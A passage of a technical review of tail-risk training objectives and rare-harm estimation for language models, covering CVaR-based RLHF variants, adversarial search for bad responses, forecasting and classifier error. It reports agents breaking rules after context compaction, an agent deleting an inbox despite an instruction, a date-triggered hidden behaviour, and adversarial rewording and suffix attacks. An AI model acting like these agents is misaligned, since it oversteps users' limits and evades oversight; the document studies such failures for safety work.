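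The experiments are also poorly suited to studying the one-in-a-million failures that motivate tail objectives. Risk-Averse RLHF used α = 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments. The reported tail scores are averages over the model's continuations of difficult prompts, which were chosen by their opening text, so they would hardly change if the model wrote something vile once in a thousand attempts at an ordinary prompt. Training on film reviews produced fewer than 25,000 responses, so the chance that a one-in-a-million response appeared at least once was about 2.5%.

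### One model for many risk levels

With Risk-Averse RLHF, a developer has to train another model to change α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose a strict setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction. α stays the same throughout a response.

Their objective is CVaR per prompt, averaged over prompts and over a range of risk levels. Let $G$ be the reward of a response minus its drift penalty, so that the worst outcomes are the lowest. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula needs a separate threshold for each prompt $x$ and risk level $\alpha$, so Liu and colleagues trained a small network to predict $b(x,\alpha)$. At each update the model writes 32 responses to each of eight prompts. If $k$ of the 32 responses to a prompt score at or below the predicted threshold,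 the network moves the threshold in proportion to

$$1 - \frac{k}{32\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, the tail should contain 3.2 responses on average. If only two responses are at or below the threshold, the factor is about +0.38 and the threshold rises. If five are, the factor is about −0.56 and the threshold falls. Three responses give little information about the tail of a single prompt, but the network can also learn from similar prompts and earlier updates. All responses above the threshold count equally, as in the capping method of Mead and colleagues.

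Because $G$ includes the drift penalty, a harmless response can also fall in the tail if it is much more likely under the trained model than under the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues made the model depend on α by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. A separate small network uses α to decide how to blend the five sets. In a model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% more parameters. Stating the risk level in the prompt gave weaker control, even when they trained the model with such prompts.

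They proved that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which, like a local optimum, may be far from the best policy. Another theorem covers risk levels between those used in training. If the model is within ε of the best possible CVaR at every training level, it is within

$$\varepsilon + 2Lh$$

at every level in between, where $h$ is the largest gap between training levels and $L$ limits how fast CVaR can change with α. In their proof, $L$ is at least the range of possible values of $G$ divided by the smallest α. They trained at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so $h$ is 0.2 and $2Lh$ is at least four times the whole range of $G$. No policy could be that far from the best, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this spacing.

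The evidence for intermediate levels therefore has to come from experiments. One of the three tasks used prompts from the data behind Safe RLHF, and a cost model scored how harmful each response was. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each test prompt and averaged the worst 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The scores below are for the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and higher is safer:

| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
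|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model comes within 0.04 of the separately trained ones, although it never trained at these four levels. When Liu and colleagues raised the input α from 0.16 to 0.46 but still measured the worst 20%, the score fell from 8.55 to 6.12, as expected.

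However, the table gives no reason to want a looser setting. The model trained only at α = 0.1 is within 0.06 of the risk-conditioned model in every column, and it beats the model trained at 0.9 even on the worst 80%. A looser setting could still be worthwhile if it made responses more helpful, but Liu and colleagues did not measure helpfulness, and a model that refused every request might do very well on their test. They also used another language model, Gemma, to judge responses, but only on safety. On the worst 20%, Gemma chose the separately trained model over the risk-conditioned one in 56% of comparisons.

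Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with Pythia-2.8B and, on the safety task, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The risk-conditioned models scored 8.61 and 8.68 on the worst 20%, which suggests the method works about equally well from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

But the results for the larger models have a pattern that is hard to explain. Liu and colleagues report 20 scores for Risk-Averse RLHF at fixed risk levels on each of three tasks for each Pythia model. Pythia-2.8B scores higher than Pythia-70M by exactly 0.05 in all 20 safety results, exactly 0.01 in all 20 film-review results, and exactly 0.005 in all 20 toxicity results. Each safety score is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so separate experiments should not differ by a constant. With Llama, the difference from Pythia-70M is 0.11 in 18 of the 20 safety results and 0.12 in the other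 two. These results can't count as evidence that the method scales until someone reproduces them.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu and colleagues return to the setting of Safe RLHF, but replace its limit on average cost with a comparison between the trained model and the reference policy at every level of cost. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of all responses does not exceed. The trained model must satisfy

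$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)^+\,dq \ \ge\ 10,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ are the developer's choice. Equal weights treat every part of the distribution alike. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$, and zero elsewhere, concentrates on the same responses as CVaR. Other choices increase the weight smoothly towards the worst responses. The distribution covers responses to all prompts together.

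The method is derived from first-order stochastic dominance, under which one policy dominates another if it is at least as good at every cost threshold. But the integral counts only the quantiles where the trained model is better, so a model can pass without dominating the reference policy. Suppose every response from the reference policy costs 0. A trained model with 95% of its responses at −20 and 5% at +100 scores 19 with equal weights and passes. With CVaR weights at α = 0.05, it scores 0 and fails.

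A constraint with CVaR weights can fail in the same way within the tail. If 99% of responses have a cost of −20 and 1% have a cost of 1,000, the improvement in four fifths of the tail gives a score of 16. The model satisfies the constraint, although its CVaR has risen from 0 to 184. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of a lower CVaR holds only if the trained model is no worse than the reference policy anywhere in the tail. They expect training to bring the model close to meeting this condition, but the constraint does not enforce it.

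To train the model, the algorithm estimates the cost distribution from sampled responses and gives each response a bonus for every quantile at or above its cost. The size of each bonus depends on how much lowering that quantile would improve the integral. A smoothed version of the comparison, taken from optimal transport theory, makes the bonuses easier to calculate and more stable.

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B three times for each choice of weights. Before reinforcement learning, the cost model classified 55% of Qwen's responses as safe. The last column below shows results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's response with one from a model trained with Safe RLHF.

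| Method | Safe responses, by the cost model | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF, by the reward model | Less harmful / tie / more harmful on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | Lower | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | Similar | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Power weights | 96% | Similar | 30% / 49% / 21% |

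With CVaR weights, the share of harmful responses falls from 7% to 3%. The comparison with equal weights also favours CVaR, and it is more informative than the comparison with Safe RLHF because only the weights change. But the equal-weights result varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, as much as the difference between the two weightings.

The CVaR version gains safety, but its responses lose more often to those of Safe RLHF on helpfulness. Its average cost is also slightly higher, since it achieves 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction. Exponential and power weights seem to offer a better trade-off, since they give up one percentage point of safe responses and stay about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

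The advantage is smaller with an independent judge. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with standard deviations between runs of about 8 and 7 points. Power weights had the clearest lead, at 30% to 21%, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. These results are modest evidence that emphasising bad responses helps on unfamiliar prompts, but they do not favour a strict cut-off at the worst fraction α over a gradual increase in weight.

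### Limiting drift instead of harm

Some tail objectives for language models target something other than harm. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, applies a risk measure to how far the model drifts from the reference policy. The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of responses without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, and lowers that of the other.

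Ra-DPO adds a term that is calculated at each token of the response. For every possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the reference policy's probability to the trained model's probability. It then applies CVaR or another risk measure to these values and sums the results over the response. Applying the risk measure at each token makes the objective nested. The tail consists of possible next tokens at one point in the text, and nobody judges whether they are harmful.

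Limiting the CVaR of the log-ratio between the reference and trained policies does little against rare harm. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in a hundred, and all other tokens become 1% less likely. The log-ratio for those other tokens is about 0.01, and they account for almost all of the reference policy's probability. The CVaR at any ordinary risk level is therefore also about 0.01, even though the harmful token has become 10,000 times as likely. And staying close to the reference policy helps only if that policy was safe.

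Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against toxic or harmful content. They aimed to preserve the model's existing abilities. For safety, they recommend adding a risk measure to methods that model cost separately, such as Safe RLHF.

Ra-DPO seems to work for its intended purpose. In tests with GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1.4B, the trained models mostly drifted less than models trained with an earlier token-by-token method that uses a plain average, and they predicted human preferences about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, the two versions of Ra-DPO won 53.9% and 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 53.0% for the better version of the earlier method and 44.7% for DPO. Without that correction, the differences were within the margin of error. These results show no loss of helpfulness,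 but they are not evidence that a limit on harmful tails would also preserve it.

### When some of the feedback is wrong

Methods that learn from human comparisons also depend on the people who make the comparisons. Ni and Lai analysed what happens when an adversary can flip some of the people's answers. In their setting, an agent runs $K$ episodes, and after each one a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference episode. The adversary sees the honest answer and may flip up to $F$ answers in total. The agent tries to maximise the CVaR of the whole episode's reward.

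Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve features of the reward it knows little about, since a false answer can do most damage there. It sets the weight before it sees the answer. They proved that regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR, grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{F}{\alpha},$$

apart from logarithms, smaller terms and a factor that depends on how the reward and people's preferences are modelled. If α falls from 1 to 0.01, the first term grows tenfold but the term for flipped answers grows a hundredfold.

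The two terms differ because CVaR can multiply the weight of a single bad episode by $1/\alpha$, but the weights must still average 1. This constraint limits the effect of ordinary uncertainty, which is spread over many episodes. An adversary can instead target false answers at the episodes with the largest weights.

Even a small number of flipped answers may therefore matter. With a million episodes and α = 0.01, the two terms are equal at 100 flipped answers, or one in 10,000. With a plain average, they would be equal at 1,000. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual damage may be smaller. Honest disagreement between people does not count as flipping, because the preference model already allows for it.

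Ni and Lai tested the algorithm only on a simulated two-step problem with nine possible choices and no language model. At α = 0.2, with 20 flipped answers in 6,000 episodes, its regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that gave every comparison the same weight had about twice the regret. A method that assumed all answers were honest sometimes did better over this short run, but with 80 flipped answers it ruled out the true reward at some point in all ten trials.

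A learned cost model can cause similar trouble without any adversary. Suppose it scores one harmful response in every thousand responses 10 points too low. The average cost then looks 0.01 lower than it is, while the CVaR at α = 0.01 can look up to 1 lower. As a developer chooses a smaller α to focus on rarer harms, the objective depends more on the scores of a few extreme responses, and the cost model's training data may contain hardly any examples of them.

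## Harms too rare to appear in training samples

If a language model gives a harmful response once in a million times, five million sampled responses will contain about five failures. Successful training makes failures even harder to find. If it lowers the rate to one in ten million, a sample of five million responses will contain no failures 61% of the time.

A tail objective does not change these counts. At a risk level α of one in a million, CVaR multiplies a failure's weight by up to a million, but this has no effect on a batch that contains no failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only if the model samples that response. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, as other responses become more likely or the model generalises from similar responses. A model that learns to refuse requests for instructions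 on making one poison may also refuse them for another, but ordinary samples cannot show whether it does if the failure is too rare to appear in them.

### Why progress slows as failures become rarer

A model with a single weight θ shows how training loses its grip. Suppose it gives a bad response with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and loses $G$ points each time. The expected penalty is $Gp$, so gradient descent lowers θ at a rate of $Gp(1-p)$. A change in θ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is small, the result is

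$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -G\,p^2.$$

This means $1/p$ grows at a constant rate. If cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes 1,000 updates, the next tenfold cut takes 10,000 and the one after that 100,000. For harm that either happens or doesn't, and is rarer than α, CVaR equals the expected loss divided by α. Using it speeds up every stage by the same factor, so each tenfold cut still takes ten times as many updates as the last.

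If each update instead lowered the logarithm of $p$ by a fixed amount, each tenfold reduction in $p$ would take the same number of updates. But the algorithm would need a bad response to learn from at every update, no matter how rarely the model produced one.

### Training a second model to find bad responses

The method of Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe, gets those responses from a second language model. For each prompt $x$, it defines a target distribution that favours responses $y$ with low reward $r$:

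$$\pi_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}.$$

Here π is the model in training, and κ sets how heavily the target weights low rewards. Suppose π gives a response with reward −5 once in a million times and otherwise gives responses with reward 2. With κ = 2, the target multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so it makes up 55% of the target distribution. Because the formula includes π, the target gives more weight to bad responses that the model might actually give than to bad text in general.

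Sampling from the target exactly is impractical, so the second model, $q$, learns to approximate it. Each update has five steps:

1. The second model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The algorithm gives each response an importance weight proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each prompt.
3. It adjusts $q$ to match the target more closely.
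4. The main model writes its own responses, and ordinary reinforcement learning estimates how to raise their average reward.
5. The algorithm adds a second loss, which lowers the log-probability that the main model assigns to $q$'s responses, in proportion to their weights.

The importance weights correct for the difference between $q$ and the target. If $q$ writes the bad response 90% of the time in the example above, each bad response gets a weight of about 0.61 and each of the others about 4.5, before scaling, which brings the bad response's weighted share back to 55%.

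An earlier version of RePULSe's second loss compared each bad response with the average of the other bad ones. This raised the probability of responses that were bad but not the worst, and the model soon learned to write them. Risk-Averse RLHF can also make such responses more likely. The final version of RePULSe avoids this by lowering the probability of every response in proportion to its weight.

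### What RePULSe achieved

Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad completion. DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. The researchers could add up the probabilities of all bad completions by running the model on each of its roughly 50,000 possible first tokens. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the total probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

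Neither method had a penalty for drifting from the original model in this test, and the text degenerated. Typical completions near the end of RePULSe training were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a strong drift penalty, the completions were varied. RePULSe still produced fewer bad completions than reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low rewards, at a similar average return.

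The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some harmless and some designed to provoke harm. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad response | −5 | −7 |
| Test responses per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
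| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

In both cases, RePULSe improved the trade-off between average return and the probability of a bad response. With the smaller model, it did so only when that probability was low. RePULSe also seemed to reduce the success of an automated attack that adds a misleading string of tokens to a prompt, although this test covered only ten prompts.

These failures were much more common than one in a million. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with CVaR, they used the worst 0.01% of the smaller model's responses and the worst 0.3% of the larger model's. They chose these levels so that rewards in the tail would be similar to those below the thresholds, which suggests that bad responses occurred roughly once in 10,000 for the smaller model and three times in 1,000 for the larger one. A one-in-a-million failure would have had only a 5% chance of appearing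 among 50,000 test responses.

RePULSe needs two sets of samples for each update, one from each model, which roughly doubles the computing time. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave it half as many updates as the other methods in the main comparison. It still did better, but probably because the other methods had almost stopped improving. With weaker drift penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe fell well behind methods that had twice as many updates. Training the Llama model took about 16 GPU-hours per run, so these experiments were far smaller than the training of commercial models.

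A safer starting model makes the search harder, because $q$ gets little signal until it finds some bad responses. RePULSe also searches only over responses, not prompts, so it could have helped with Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents only if the training prompts had included a similar situation. And the developer ends up with a second model trained to be harmful, which could cause damage if it leaked.

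### Extrapolating from the worst observed costs

Instead of searching for rare failures, a developer can estimate their severity from milder ones. Extreme-value theory says that for many distributions, the costs above a high enough threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(C > u + x \mid C > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. The cost has a maximum if ξ is negative, but very large costs remain possible if ξ is positive.

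Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes cost more than 10, and the fitted scale is 5. The cost that the agent should exceed only once in a million episodes is then

$$10 + \frac{5}{\xi}\left(10^{4\xi} - 1\right).$$

| Shape ξ | Cost exceeded once in a million episodes |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 86 |
| 0.3 | 257 |

With 100 observations above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.11 when its true value is 0.1. All three rows are therefore roughly compatible with the same data, even before allowing for error in the scale.

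*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, an algorithm that uses this kind of extrapolation. EVO fits the distribution to costs above the average, then requires the average plus a high quantile of the fitted excess to stay within the limit. It also replays extreme episodes more often. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, EVO's average cost either started within the limit of 25 or quickly fell within it, and then stayed there. Its returns were comparable to those of constrained policy optimisation, which limits only the average cost.

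But an average cost below the limit is weak evidence about events that occur once in a million episodes. The theory requires a high threshold, and the average cost is not high. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can fail when extreme costs differ little from normal ones. To get more data, they reuse episodes from earlier policies and multiply each cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This can correct an average, but it distorts the shape of the distribution. For example, an old episode with a cost of 50 and a ratio of 0.5 becomes one with a cost of 25, when it should count as half an episode with a cost of 50.

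*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning Using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji, Wang and colleagues) uses the same distribution to make a critic's estimates of the tail less noisy. In its experiments, a robot had a 5% chance of an "extreme" penalty whenever it ran too fast or entered a danger zone, so training would have included many of these penalties.

All such extrapolation assumes that the unseen tail follows the same pattern as the observed one. Records of an agent's small overspends may predict a large overspend, but they contain no information about whether the agent will publish a customer's passwords. The method also can't extrapolate when harm is recorded only as yes or no, because every failure is then recorded as equally severe.

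### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues avoid the yes-or-no problem by measuring how likely each query is to elicit the harmful behaviour. This probability varies continuously even if the model never misbehaves during testing. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.

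Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
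| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasts on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and number of queries forecast, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

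Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model to compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the total probability of a harmful response. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sample from that version, and use importance weights to calculate the rate for the original. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

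Unlike RePULSe, this method only measures the risk. It also relies on the unsafe version producing every important kind of harm the original might produce. If the unsafe version almost never produces one of these kinds, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per query, which is too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

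Forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as those in the evaluation set, but Angell and colleagues show that rewording a query can greatly change the risk of a harmful response. They estimated that Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" When another model reworded the question as "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate rose to 19%. Their forecasts of the worst case were accurate on new queries, but they split a pool of reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could be in both the evaluation set and the test set.

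### Estimating a failure without finding one

If a model behaves well until it sees evidence that the year is 2032, sampling cannot reveal the change in behaviour unless a test input contains such evidence. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses this example to argue for methods that examine a model's internals. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had set out the general problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to sample, given a model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs.

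"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two ways to estimate these probabilities in small transformers with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling here means searching for inputs that trigger the output and correcting the estimate for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One version splits each activation into two parts and treats them as independent, so the parts from 10,000 inputs can be recombined in 100 million ways. Some of these combinations may produce the rare output even if none of the original inputs did.

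Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than direct sampling. This was a setback for predicting failures from internals alone. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none and gives an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation mostly overestimates rare events, because the activations have heavy tails and their parts are not really independent.

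The follow-up proposes reaching the rare event in stages. If a score measures how close an input comes to triggering the output, a one-in-a-million event may split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 samples per step, that takes 6,000 samples instead of millions. The method needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to triggering the output, and such a score may not exist for a trigger such as a specific date.

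*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. Its experiments concerned the readability of simple stories, so the framework's value for rare harm remains to be shown. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models whose internals the tester cannot see.

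| Method | Assumption about the unseen tail |
|---|---|
| RePULSe | The second model can find the important bad responses to the training prompts |
| Generalised Pareto fit | Rarer costs continue the pattern of the highest observed ones |
| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | Risk keeps rising along the fitted line, and users send similar queries |
| Sampling from an unsafe version | The unsafe version covers the same kinds of harm as the original |
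| Activation extrapolation | A simple distribution describes activations that no test produced |
| Estimation in stages | Intermediate scores lead towards the failure |

Developers could also use a good estimate of a behaviour's probability in training, by adjusting the model to lower that estimate. Wu and Hilton describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. If the search finds no such inputs, adversarial training has no failures to train on, but an estimate based on the model's internals might still show how to adjust the weights. Nobody has yet shown that this works for rare harms in a large model, and AISI lists low-probability estimation among its open research problems.

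### When false alarms outnumber real harms

All these methods need something to decide which outputs are harmful. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If one response in a million is harmful, a million responses produce on average 0.9 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)},$$

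where $p$ is the rate of harm, $s$ is the share of harmful responses that the classifier detects, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate.

| Rate of harm | Correct flags per million responses | False flags per million responses | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

The classifier is therefore useful early in training but almost useless later. If false alarms score as badly as real harms, the tail of a CVaR objective at α = 0.001 will consist almost entirely of false alarms. Training would then teach the model to avoid whatever confuses the classifier, such as frank answers to medical questions.

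Improvements in safety are also hard to measure with this classifier. A model that causes harm once in 100,000 responses has a flag rate of 0.1009%, and one that causes harm a tenth as often has a rate of 0.1001%. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 120 million responses from each model.

Searching for bad responses helps with this problem only if real harms score lower than false alarms. RePULSe's target multiplies the probability of every response with the same reward by the same factor, so it does not change the ratio of real harms to false alarms with the same score. With κ = 2, a gap of 3.5 points multiplies the ratio of harms to false alarms by about 1,100, enough to offset the 1,000 false alarms per harm. Zhao and colleagues set low thresholds because a higher threshold would have caught more bad responses, but also more that were merely nonsensical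 or irrelevant.

A second classifier could help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, both will flag, on average, 0.81 real harms and one false alarm per million responses. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. If the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms, 100 remain per million responses, and fewer than 1% of the responses flagged by both are harmful.

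People can also check the flags. Five million training responses would produce about 5,000 flags, which would take 83 hours to check at a minute each. At a billion responses a day, a developer would have a million flags daily and need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of false alarms, about 11 false alarms would remain for every real harm.

A severity-weighted audit would focus this effort on the flags that could matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags suggest severe harm. Reviewers could check all 50 and a random 5% of the rest, then weight each harm found in the random sample by 20. They would check about 98 responses instead of 1,000 and still get an unbiased estimate of the total harm among the flags. The severity scores only need to be good enough to guide which flags get checked, because reviewers decide which harms are real.

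Reviewing flagged responses cannot reveal harms that the classifier misses. Reviewers can check a random sample of unflagged responses, but finding no harm in 3,000 of them shows only that the rate of harm among unflagged responses is probably below one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues warn that language-model judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that escapes detection. A tail objective would not train the model to avoid such harm, because the judge would score it as harmless.

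## Whether language-model agents need randomisation and memory

An agent that maximises reward within a CVaR limit may have to keep track of its accumulated cost and leave one choice to chance. A language model already reads its own earlier text and samples its tokens, so it may be able to do both without any extra machinery. The argument for this has six steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent needs to remember only the unused part of its threshold, and to randomise between at most two policies | Proved for finite problems with episodes of fixed length |
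| 2. A language model chooses each token in the light of the whole text so far, so it has access to every cost that the text shows | True by definition |
| 3. A single response has no cost until it is complete | True by definition, if a cost model scores whole responses |
| 4. A model that samples its tokens can reproduce any random choice between policies | Derived from the rules of conditional probability |
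| 5. With a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the best policy is random anyway | Proved for limits on average cost, and derived from that for CVaR |
| 6. Training finds a policy that uses this memory and randomness well | Conjecture |

The first five steps establish only that a suitable policy exists among those a language model can represent. Results from simulated robot navigation give some reason to doubt the sixth step. An algorithm that gave the agent its accumulated cost met its tail limits but earned less reward than one that did not give the agent this information.

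### Context as memory

Within a single response, the model has nothing to keep track of, because the unused threshold stays at $b$ until the last token.

An agent that runs commands over many steps can cause harm along the way. If the maintenance agent deletes some files and the server replies that a customer's records are missing, that reply becomes part of the text, and the agent can take it into account in the next job. This works as long as the reply stays in the text, the text shows the harm, and all the harm that matters occurs in the same episode, but each of these conditions can fail.

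In the safe/gamble example, an agent that remembers its first cost achieves a CVaR of 13, compared with 14 for an agent that cannot remember it. If the record of that cost disappears at random in a fraction $m$ of episodes, the best achievable CVaR is $13 + m$.

### How agents shorten their context

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks overflow it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction. When the text approaches the limit, the program running the agent asks a model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the text with the summary. Most coding agents do this at 90–95% of the window, and UK AISI's evaluation software does it at 90% by default.

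Whether a record of the agent's past harm survives depends on how its context is shortened. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can keep recent turns word for word and replace the standard summarisation prompt with their own. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method that clears the oldest tool results first and leaves a placeholder. For the maintenance agent, an old tool result may be the only evidence that it destroyed a file. OpenAI compacts the text into an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so an auditor cannot read it to check what was kept.

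Salle and colleagues measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restates a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, although both were prompted to include constraints that should persist.

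In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the first kind from its own files, but the second kind often exists only in the conversation.

An agent can break a rule when the rule is lost from its context. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so with the full text in view. After one compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% to 59%. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave the model GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to 0%. These summaries were deliberately short. When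 Chen shortened them from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

An agent similarly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite an instruction to ask first (Goldman, 2026). The same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explains in a post that Willison quotes that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

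None of this evidence concerns a running total of harm. But such a total resembles the instructions that summaries tend to lose, in that the agent can finish its task without either. Benchmark scores may not reveal the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether Salle and colleagues compacted the models' text often or rarely.

Bäuerle and Ott's result means that a summary can drop the whole history of past costs if it keeps the unused threshold and whatever the agent needs to know about the current state of its task. Chen prevented violations by copying the rules back into the text after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. A program could insert the unused threshold the same way, using a few more tokens.

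Another option is to train the agent to summarise. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes compaction in reinforcement learning, so the agent's later success affects how it learns to summarise. If the training objective included a tail cost, the agent might learn to keep the running total in its summaries, but this is a conjecture.

### Costs that never enter the text

A longer context does not help if the agent never learns what harm it did. For example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and most of the resulting harm happened outside the conversation.

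Partial information provides much of the benefit of memory. Suppose the agent in the safe/gamble example cannot see its first cost but receives a report of it that is right 90% of the time, and gambles only when the reported cost is 10. Its CVaR is then 13.2, compared with 14 without the report. Better incident reports would help an agent like this more than a larger context window would.

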